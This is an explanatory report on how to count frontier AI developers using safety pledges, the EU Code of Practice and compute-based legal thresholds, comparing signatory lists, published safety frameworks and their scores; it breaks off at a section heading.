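# Counting frontier AI developers from safety pledges and regulatory thresholds

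## What does it mean to count frontier developers from a list?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody knows exactly how many there are, because the count depends on where one draws the line below the leaders and many companies keep the details of their training private. People who need a number tend to take one from a document that governments produced for another purpose. In 2023 the White House collected voluntary safety pledges from a group of AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The European Union has a Code of Practice that companies may sign, and its AI Act sets a threshold above which developers take on extra legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the largest models.

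Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of frontier developers have published a safety framework, a document on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Counting the frameworks is easy, but she also has to choose a denominator. If she uses the Seoul signatories, the share will be high, because they all promised to publish a framework. If she uses the developers that fall under California's law, the share may be different, and she will first have to work out who they are. Her result depends mostly on her choice of roster, meaning any set of developers that people use as a count.

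As of late 2026, no government keeps a complete register of frontier developers, but two laws come close to requiring one. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's strictest category of model, while protecting trade secrets. This would list models rather than developers. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a state office to publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement, starting 1 January 2027. That list could omit companies that should have filed but didn't. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could afford the specific fine for not filing, which is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid fee and any other penalties.

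Counting from scratch is slow and never quite finished. For *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) searched benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and web pages in fifteen languages other than English. They confirmed 81 models above their chosen size and found another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell. They noted that some laboratories may train large models and never announce them. They thought it would be useful to know which organisations could build such models, but left that question outside the project. Using an existing list is much quicker. Anyone can look up the signatories of a pledge in a few minutes, the list carries a date, and the companies themselves have confirmed that they belong on it.

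### Signing up and being covered

A signatory roster consists of the organisations that agreed to a voluntary text, while a rule-based roster consists of those that meet a legal definition, whether or not anyone has published their names.

It is easier to check whether a company belongs on the list for the EU Code than for California's SB 53. The European Commission publishes the Code's signatories, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic, explains. Checking a company against SB 53 requires knowing how many operations went into its largest model and how much the company and its affiliates earned in the previous year. Private companies often publish neither. Regulators do not always disclose company names either. In August 2026 the Commission sent its first formal information requests under the AI Act. Some concerned safety and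 security, and according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission has not publicly identified the companies that received those.

Names also come and go differently on the two kinds of list. A company joins a pledge on the date it signs, but it can come under a rule without anyone noticing. If it trained a large enough model in spring and its revenue for the year passed $500 million in December, it becomes a large frontier developer on the following January 1.

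Signatory lists have their own bias, self-selection, because organisations choose whether to sign. A company well behind the leaders may sign for the publicity of appearing beside them, while a leading company may refuse because it dislikes the text. Meta, whose largest models are well above the EU threshold, declined to sign the EU Code, as the trade news site PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A count based on the Code alone would have missed one of the richest AI developers in the world.

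### Training compute

The legal definitions are based on one quantity, training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines it as the total number of operations needed to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is a total, not a speed. The paper gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 x 10^20 in a week.

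Outsiders can estimate the total from two numbers: how many parameters a model has (the adjustable values inside it) and how many tokens, or fragments of text, the developer trained it on. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, at roughly twice the effort. That comes to about six operations per parameter per token:

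training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good case because Meta published both inputs. According to Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 x 10^25. The match is reassuring, although Meta's engineers may have used the same formula. The European Commission's approach fits the formula too. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted in Sayssa's *Training compute* (2025), compute is typically proportional to parameters multiplied by training examples. An example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and a total of 7.5 x 10^22 FLOP, which is about six times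 the parameters multiplied by the tokens.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should take the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this and treats the formula as the standard approximation. Using the full parameter count would inflate the result, possibly several times over, and could wrongly place a developer above a legal threshold.

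When a developer keeps its token count private, an analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. PPC Land's report includes a model that used 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP over 370,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 490 trillion operations per second per chip, around half of the H100's rated peak. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data during training, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of peak speed, which outsiders usually have to guess.

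There is also disagreement about which training compute to count. The formula covers pre-training, the long main run. Developers then fine-tune the model and train it further on human feedback. Heim and Koessler would leave that later work out, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. EU law leans toward counting it, and New York's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The choice doesn't affect which thresholds Llama 3.1 405B crosses, but an extra 14% would put a model with 9 x 10^24 FLOP of pre-training just past 10^25. The percentages date from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, so the choice probably matters more now.

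### Ten to the twenty-fifth and ten to the twenty-sixth

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, which is ten times as much computation. Running at full speed for a week, it would take about 53,000 A100 chips to perform 10^25 operations and about 530,000 to perform 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that the two runs would cost about $7 million and $70 million, using a 2024 rental price that they call optimistic and leaving out staff and experiments. Both costs fall as chips get cheaper, but on the same chips at the same rent, the larger run still costs ten times as much.

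Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the compute of the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's. If it were the only large model Meta had ever trained, Meta would belong on the EU's list but not on California's, solely because the thresholds differ.

But Heim and Koessler report that the compute developers use to train AI models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the leaders' training compute grows tenfold in about 20 months.

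A compute threshold applies to models, so counting developers takes further decisions. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in a list from about mid-2025. OpenAI had trained eight of them, and the full list contains twelve company names, so the same list could be reported as 33 frontier systems or 12 frontier developers. The number of developers also depends on whether merged organisations are counted separately. Google merged its Google Brain team with DeepMind in 2023, but Rahman and colleagues still list Google and DeepMind separately when they rank organisations by number of models. They credit a model built jointly by two organisations to both, so the company totals add up to more than the number of models.

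### Too many names and too few

Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. Survey statisticians have the same worry about any list that stands in for a population. They call it over-coverage when a list includes organisations outside the population being counted, and under-coverage when it omits organisations that belong. A list can have both errors, which then partly cancel out in the total and become harder to notice.

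Suppose an industry has exactly ten frontier developers, A to J. A published list names eight companies, A to F plus X and Y, two firms that sell software built on other companies' models. Eight is a reasonable estimate of the number of developers, but the list is much less accurate about who they are, since it includes two companies that don't belong and omits four that do.

Three measures capture this, and computer scientists call them precision, recall and the Jaccard index. Precision is the share of the list that belongs, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the population that is on the list, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The Jaccard index is the number of names in both the list and the population divided by the number in either, which is 6 out of 12 (A to J plus X and Y), or 50%.

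The three measures respond to different mistakes, so one number isn't enough. Suppose two more developers, K and L, were found to be training large models in secret. The share of the list that belongs stays at 75%, since the list hasn't changed. The share of the population on the list drops to 6 out of 12, or 50%, and the overlap drops to 6 out of 14, or 43%. The share of the list that belongs is the easiest to compute, because checking eight names takes far less work than searching for every developer that should be on the list, but it never reflects undisclosed developers.

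Or suppose that X is a subsidiary of A. The list then has seven distinct developers, six of whom belong, so precision rises to 86% and the overlap rises to 6 out of 11, or 55%, only because of a decision about corporate ownership. A very short list can also score well on one measure and badly on another. A list of only A, B, C and D has a precision of 100% but a recall of 40%.

The toy industry has ten real developers by assumption, but in the actual industry someone has to choose which developers count. One option is to use a compute-based count, which treats the developers whose models are estimated to exceed a given amount of training compute as the population. This count is itself an approximation. Epoch AI counted 33 models above its threshold, but could not confidently rule out another 22 that it thought fell below. The other option is to compare two lists directly without claiming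 which is right. The overlap measure suits this comparison because it is the same whichever list one starts from.

### The rosters and their dates

The date of a list matters because it describes the industry when a pledge was signed or a law took effect, and AI companies rise and fall quickly. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. California and New York share the same two tests, more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue, according to LexBlog. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois follows with SB 315, which has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

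| Roster | Date | Issuer | Voluntary or binding | What puts a name on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | US White House | Voluntary | Agreeing to the pledges |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Voluntary | Agreeing to the commitments |
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | European Commission; independent experts drafted it | Voluntary | Signing the Code |
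| EU systemic-risk threshold | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Union | Binding | Providing a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State of California | Binding | A model above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue over $500 million with affiliates in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State of New York | Binding | The same two tests; filing a statement puts the name on the public list |
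| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | State of Illinois | Binding | Meeting the definition in the statute |

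## Who signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments?

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined on 7 February 2025: the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese model developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

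Writers give the number of signatories as either 16 or 20. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on AI risks, gives 16, the correct number for the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives 20 but dates them all to May 2024. The counts differ because the governments' press release still lists only the original 16, and the British government added the other four on a separate web page.

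### How a company got on the list

Little is on record about how the companies came to sign. According to the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK and South Korea "secured commitment" from the 16, which suggests that officials approached the companies. The release also describes the pledge as building on agreements from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park six months earlier, so officials probably began with companies they already knew. It doesn't mention any company that refused.

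The four later signatories joined with even less publicity. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, learned of them from an update to the UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the UK technology ministry did not respond to its requests for comment. The page's update log records only that officials added organisations that had agreed to the commitments.

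AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text from September 2024, has no procedure for joining, leaving or expelling a company, and no conditions that a signatory must meet. A company therefore stays on the list even if it breaks its promises or stops training large models. As of June 2026, the government's log had two entries, for the original publication and the four additions, so there is no record of a withdrawal or removal.

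The British government nevertheless presented the list as a nearly complete count of the major AI companies. Its press release described the 16 companies as representing "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but officials gave no criteria for significance.

### A definition with no number in it

The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that is highly capable, handles many kinds of task and can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Unlike the EU and California laws, they give no compute figure, and they set no benchmark score. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a mostly Chinese group of experts and companies, also defines frontier AI by capability. It rejects fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute because the boundary moves as the technology improves.

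Read strictly, the Seoul definition covers only models that equal the best in existence, which only a handful of companies have at any given time. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that was well behind the leaders when it signed may have had no model they covered. The standard also rises whenever a leader releases a better model, so a model that met the definition in May 2024 could fail it six months later.

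Governments don't have to keep revising a definition like this, but it is hard to use as a test. If someone objected that Naver, a South Korean internet company, had no model in May 2024 that could match OpenAI's, the text would give no way to compare their models, and no office would have the job of deciding. The answer wouldn't affect the list, because the text doesn't require signatories to have a frontier model.

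### What the signatories promised

Most of the eight numbered paragraphs in the commitments describe one procedure for managing risk. A signatory assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and monitors how close its models are to them. It explains in advance how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model crosses one. Signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds.

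In the remaining paragraphs, the companies commit to invest in these methods, assign internal responsibility for them, and be open about how they apply them. Signatories also agreed to follow current good practice, such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

Most of this is difficult for an outsider to check, except the promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates that summit to 10 and 11 February 2025. The four late signatories joined on the Friday before it began, so they could hardly have written a framework from scratch in time.

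The companies set their own thresholds, which they can base on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use it. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments. They may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm.

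There is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the record of earlier promises was mixed. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts that Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given access. When the magazine asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves".

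### Who published a safety framework

Three companies had a framework before the summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind had adopted one by the time of the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from these frameworks. Signing therefore required little new publication from the three companies.

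The best record of what the signatories did comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Around March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 11 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Seven had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

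NVIDIA then published its framework, bringing the total to twelve. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already gives that total. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a November update, gives a total of at least twelve, more than half of them announced during 2025. If these are the same twelve, most came out in the first three months of the year, around the Paris summit. The deadline probably pushed some companies to publish.

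In December 2025 METR still listed twelve frameworks and six companies without one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised in early 2026) lists the same six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Any of them could have published a framework since then.

Mistral may also have written a framework that it hasn't published. It signed the EU Code of Practice, and Stelling and colleagues point out that signatories supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

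The researcher who wanted to know what share of frontier developers have published a safety framework would get 12 out of 20, or 60%, from the Seoul list. That is low, given that all 20 companies promised to publish one. The share rises to 12 out of 18, or 67%, if she leaves out IBM and Samsung, and to 14 out of 20, or 70%, if she accepts their documents as frameworks. Published counts of the companies that failed to deliver differ for the same reason. Stelling and colleagues name six, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight, all those outside the twelve.

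METR counts the framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, but doesn't count IBM or Samsung. That distinction isn't obviously right. Cohere's framework mostly concerns malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere declined to cover radiological and nuclear risks or models that replicate themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. The Seoul text asks for a focus on severe risks without listing any, so one could reasonably count Cohere or not.

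### What the frameworks contain

A stricter count might include only the frameworks that contain the promise to stop. In its December 2025 edition, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have both. By that standard, 30% of the signatories met the commitment. Requiring both may be too strict, since a promise "not to develop or deploy" could mean that stopping either one is enough.

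The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the companies in February 2025, when the deadline passed. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, ten of the original 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both published something by then or soon after. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

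Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. The median overall score was 18%. The criteria are demanding enough that a company that copied the best passage on every subject from its competitors would have scored only 54%. Stelling and colleagues work or used to work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third.

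These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, even though it had committed in its framework to share test results. The next month it published a final version of the framework, which omitted specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

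Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that METR and Stelling and colleagues had assessed, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists nine versions, up to 3.4. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported fuller frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, but found that some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a new document from one of these companies is weaker evidence that it is honoring its Seoul commitments.

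### What the 20 companies did

Some signatories were training models near the largest scale anyone had reached, others were training smaller ones, and five mainly sold chips, cloud computing, devices or business software. The table sorts them by what they were doing when they joined and gives each framework's score from Stelling and colleagues. The sorting is a rough judgement, because many companies did not disclose their training compute.

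| Organisation | Home | Main activity on joining | Public safety framework, early 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Training near the largest scale | Yes | 34% |
| Google | US | Training near the largest scale | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | US | Training near the largest scale | Yes | 21% |
| Mistral AI | France | Training near the largest scale | No | – |
| OpenAI | US | Training near the largest scale | Yes | 33% |
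| xAI | US | Training near the largest scale | Yes | 16% |
| 01.AI | China | Training smaller models | No | – |
| Cohere | Canada | Training smaller models | Yes | 8% |
| G42 | UAE | Training smaller models | Yes | 24% |
| Inflection AI | US | Training smaller models | No | – |
| Magic | US | Training smaller models | Yes | 11% |
| MiniMax | China | Training smaller models | No | – |
| Naver | South Korea | Training smaller models | Yes | 10% |
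| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Training smaller models | No | – |
| Zhipu AI | China | Training smaller models | No | – |
| Amazon | US | Cloud computing | Yes | 18% |
| IBM | US | Business software and cloud computing | Summary of existing practice | – |
| Microsoft | US | Software and cloud computing | Yes | 18% |
| NVIDIA | US | Chips | Yes | 16% |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Devices and chips | On-device AI only | – |

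Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI clearly belong in the top group. Two months after signing, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost four times the compute of the EU threshold. Mistral and xAI were smaller and could arguably move down a group, while Inflection and Zhipu had trained fairly large models and could move up. Amazon and Microsoft trained their own models too, although their main business in AI was renting out computers and selling access to other companies' models.

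Depending on these choices, between four and eight of the 20 signatories (20% to 40%) were training near the largest scale, so the Seoul list greatly overcounts frontier developers in that sense. Five of the six companies at the top published a framework, compared with four of the nine that trained smaller models and three of the five suppliers. A tighter list could therefore start from the twelve signatories that published, although this would leave out Mistral.

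### Who never joined

The list also omits Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that Stelling and colleagues single out for neither signing nor publishing a framework. NVIDIA joined the list on 7 February 2025, but DeepSeek did not. MLex reported that NVIDIA's share price had fallen sharply in the preceding weeks, after DeepSeek's app became widely known. Apple, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent aren't on the list either. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance.

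Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, but they have a financial stake in companies that did. According to MLex, both backed MiniMax, and Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group also backed Zhipu.

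## Who signed the EU Code of Practice?

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission named 26 companies that had signed its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. By September 2026 eight had left and three others had joined, bringing the total to 21. The Commission lists the current signatories on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and mentions xAI in a separate sentence below the list because xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters. None of the companies with very large models joined or left in that time.

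Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act's compulsory rules for providers of general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that declines can show its compliance in other ways. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, but most companies with a reason to sign the Code are far from the frontier.

### What the three chapters cover

EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the final text, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for providers to record the model information that the Act requires. Five of the measures concern copyright. One of these is for providers collecting text from the web to identify and respect the rights that website owners have reserved.

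The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model, and training such a model doesn't take much compute. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and Meta used about 380 times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the rental price behind Heim and Koessler's cost estimates, a training run of 10^23 FLOP would cost around $70,000, which many start-ups could afford.

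The Safety and Security chapter is the longest, and it concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a provider has to assess each of these models for four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The provider also has to look for other serious risks, such as threats to public health. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and compares the results with limits it set in advance. Providers choose their own limits, but fixing them early makes it harder to loosen them when a release date is near. If a risk is above its limit, the provider should add safeguards and repeat the assessment before releasing the model.

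The provider also has to write a safety framework, as in the Seoul commitments, and a report on how each model complies with it. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, but the Code only requires a provider to publish summaries, and only when its model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. Mistral may therefore have a framework that outsiders haven't seen.

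### How a company signs

A company joins by sending a form to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, has to sign it. There is no deadline, although the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a "potential future provider" may sign too, so a company can get on the list before it has a model. The Code clearly allows a company to withdraw at any time, whereas the Seoul text has no clear rule on leaving.

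The Commission names only the signatories that agree to publication, so there may be others. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, with the first review due by mid-2027, and will invite signatories to sign any updated version. Some companies could then drop off the list just because they didn't sign again.

Companies may also leave out a chapter, although they lose the benefits of signing for that part. xAI is the only company the Commission identifies as having done so. It signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. A count of frontier developers based only on the Commission's bulleted list would wrongly omit xAI, since CSET gives its Grok 3 model as an example of one above the systemic-risk threshold.

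The companies with legal duties under the Safety and Security chapter would make a much better roster of the frontier than the full list of signatories, because the chapter covers only the most advanced models. But the Commission doesn't list them separately, and companies without a systemic-risk model may also sign the chapter if they specify which of their models it will apply to. If the 21 full signatories accepted all three chapters, as the separate note about xAI implies, then 22 companies have signed a chapter meant for a handful. Identifying the frontier developers among them requires looking at what each company has built.

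### Who joined and who left

Eighteen companies were on both the first list and the latest one. The eight no longer listed are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing. The three additions are AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA.

The list changed in at least two steps. The European Commission's page from 4 August 2025 has the original 26 names. A later version, probably from early 2026, has 28. Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA had joined, and re-inventa had replaced Re-AuditIA. This may have been the same company under a new name, but the Commission didn't explain the substitution. On 1 August 2026 the page had the present 21 names, with AI Studio Delta added and re-inventa and seven of the original signatories removed. The list was the same on 9 September.

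Published totals differ partly because some include xAI and others don't. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported 26 full signatories in August 2025. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, gave 29 signatories in February 2026, which fits the 28 names plus xAI. Only two companies joined between those dates, although the totals differ by three.

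The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. The companies may have withdrawn or asked the Commission to stop publishing their names. Officials may also have removed companies that didn't provide a general-purpose model and had no real plans to.

The eight names disappeared in the months before 2 August 2026. Until that date, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, the Commission couldn't demand information, inspect models or order a recall. The timing suggests that enforcement had something to do with the disappearances. A small company that had signed for the publicity might have had second thoughts, and the AI Office would have had a reason to tidy the list. None of the eight is well known for developing AI models, which would fit either explanation.

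### What the signatories build

The table sorts the current signatories by the models they have developed. "Very large" means a company has probably trained a model near or above the systemic-risk threshold, and "smaller" covers other companies with a recognisable model of their own.

| Signatory | Type of developer | Own models | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Very large | Nova | Since August 2025 |
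| Anthropic | Very large | Claude | Since August 2025 |
| Google | Very large | Gemini | Since August 2025 |
| Microsoft | Very large | MAI, Phi | Since August 2025 |
| Mistral AI | Very large | Mistral | Since August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Very large | GPT | Since August 2025 |
| xAI (one chapter) | Very large | Grok | Since August 2025 |
| Aleph Alpha | Smaller | Pharia | Since August 2025 |
| Almawave | Smaller | Velvet | Since August 2025 |
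| Black Forest Labs | Smaller | FLUX (images) | Joined later |
| Bria AI | Smaller | Bria (images) | Since August 2025 |
| Cohere | Smaller | Command | Since August 2025 |
| Domyn | Smaller | Domyn | Since August 2025 |
| Fastweb | Smaller | MIIA | Since August 2025 |
| IBM | Smaller | Granite | Since August 2025 |
| LINAGORA | Smaller | Lucie | Joined later |
| Pleias | Smaller | Pleias | Since August 2025 |
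| ServiceNow | Smaller | Apriel | Since August 2025 |
| WRITER | Smaller | Palmyra | Since August 2025 |
| AI Studio Delta | Hard to identify | – | Joined later |
| Dweve | Hard to identify | – | Since August 2025 |
| Open Hippo | Hard to identify | – | Since August 2025 |

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are the clearest cases, since CSET lists a model from each as above the systemic-risk threshold. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral are less certain. The table of Seoul signatories lists Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers, but they count as developers here because the Code concerns the models they train. AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo may each have a model that few people have noticed, or may only be planning one.

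By this classification, seven of the 22 companies (32%) develop very large models, compared with seven of 27 (26%) in August 2025. Precision, the share of listed companies that belong in the count, improved only because small companies left. Someone who used the total as a count of frontier developers would think that almost a fifth of them had gone, when the number of very large developers hadn't changed.

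The share of signatories with safety frameworks is much lower for the full list than for the top group. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR had counted by December 2025, seven are on the EU list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. That is 32% of the 22 signatories, compared with 60% of the Seoul list. Among the seven developers of very large models, the share is 86%, with Mistral the only exception. The figure for the full list is low mainly because it includes companies that neither the Code nor the Seoul commitments would require to have a framework.

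### Who is missing

Meta is the most important company that did not sign. It publicly refused before the Commission released the first list of signatories, as Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, along with other reporters at the time. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

No version of the list includes any of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu. NVIDIA and Apple are also missing, although both train models. So are six other companies that signed the Seoul commitments: G42, Inflection, Magic, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. Some of these companies may have had no reason to sign, since a company that doesn't offer a general-purpose model in the EU has no duties there. Others may have signed without agreeing to be named,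 though Meta publicly refused to sign.

The Code also misses many smaller providers. Some of the AI Office's August 2026 information requests went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq. If none of these companies had signed the Code, its 22 signatories would make up at most about 40% of the two groups combined. The share could be higher if some had signed.

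The August requests also suggest that the AI Office has a working list of frontier companies. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Officials must have had some idea of which providers to ask. If the Commission ever published its list, researchers could use it as a roster of the frontier.

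Meta did sign a different, similarly named EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the labelling code in November 2026. They include Google, OpenAI and Mistral, but also the airline Lufthansa and the jeweller Bulgari, because that code covers companies that use generative AI as well as those that develop it. A report that several hundred companies have signed "the EU's AI code of practice" is probably about the labelling code.

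### The Signatory Taskforce

In early 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, where companies that have signed the general-purpose Code discuss how to apply it. The AI Office chairs the meetings. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*, reports that members can comment on draft guidance and discuss new research. Membership is optional, but the Commission said most signatories had joined. There were 29 signatories at the time, so the taskforce had at least 15 members.

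The Commission publishes the members' names in the Taskforce's rulebook, or vademecum. This gives researchers a second, shorter list, though not necessarily a better one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice signatories*, names OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members. Attending meetings takes more effort than signing a form, so the members are probably the signatories that take the Code most seriously. But a small company that wants to influence EU rules has as much reason to attend as a frontier developer. Only signatories can join, so Meta and the Chinese developers are missing from this list too.

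The Taskforce has to meet at least once a year, but it held its first four meetings between the end of January and 17 July 2026. The July meeting was about two weeks before enforcement began. CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the July agenda covered the Copyright chapter as well as the Safety and Security chapter.

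## Which developers does the EU compute threshold cover?

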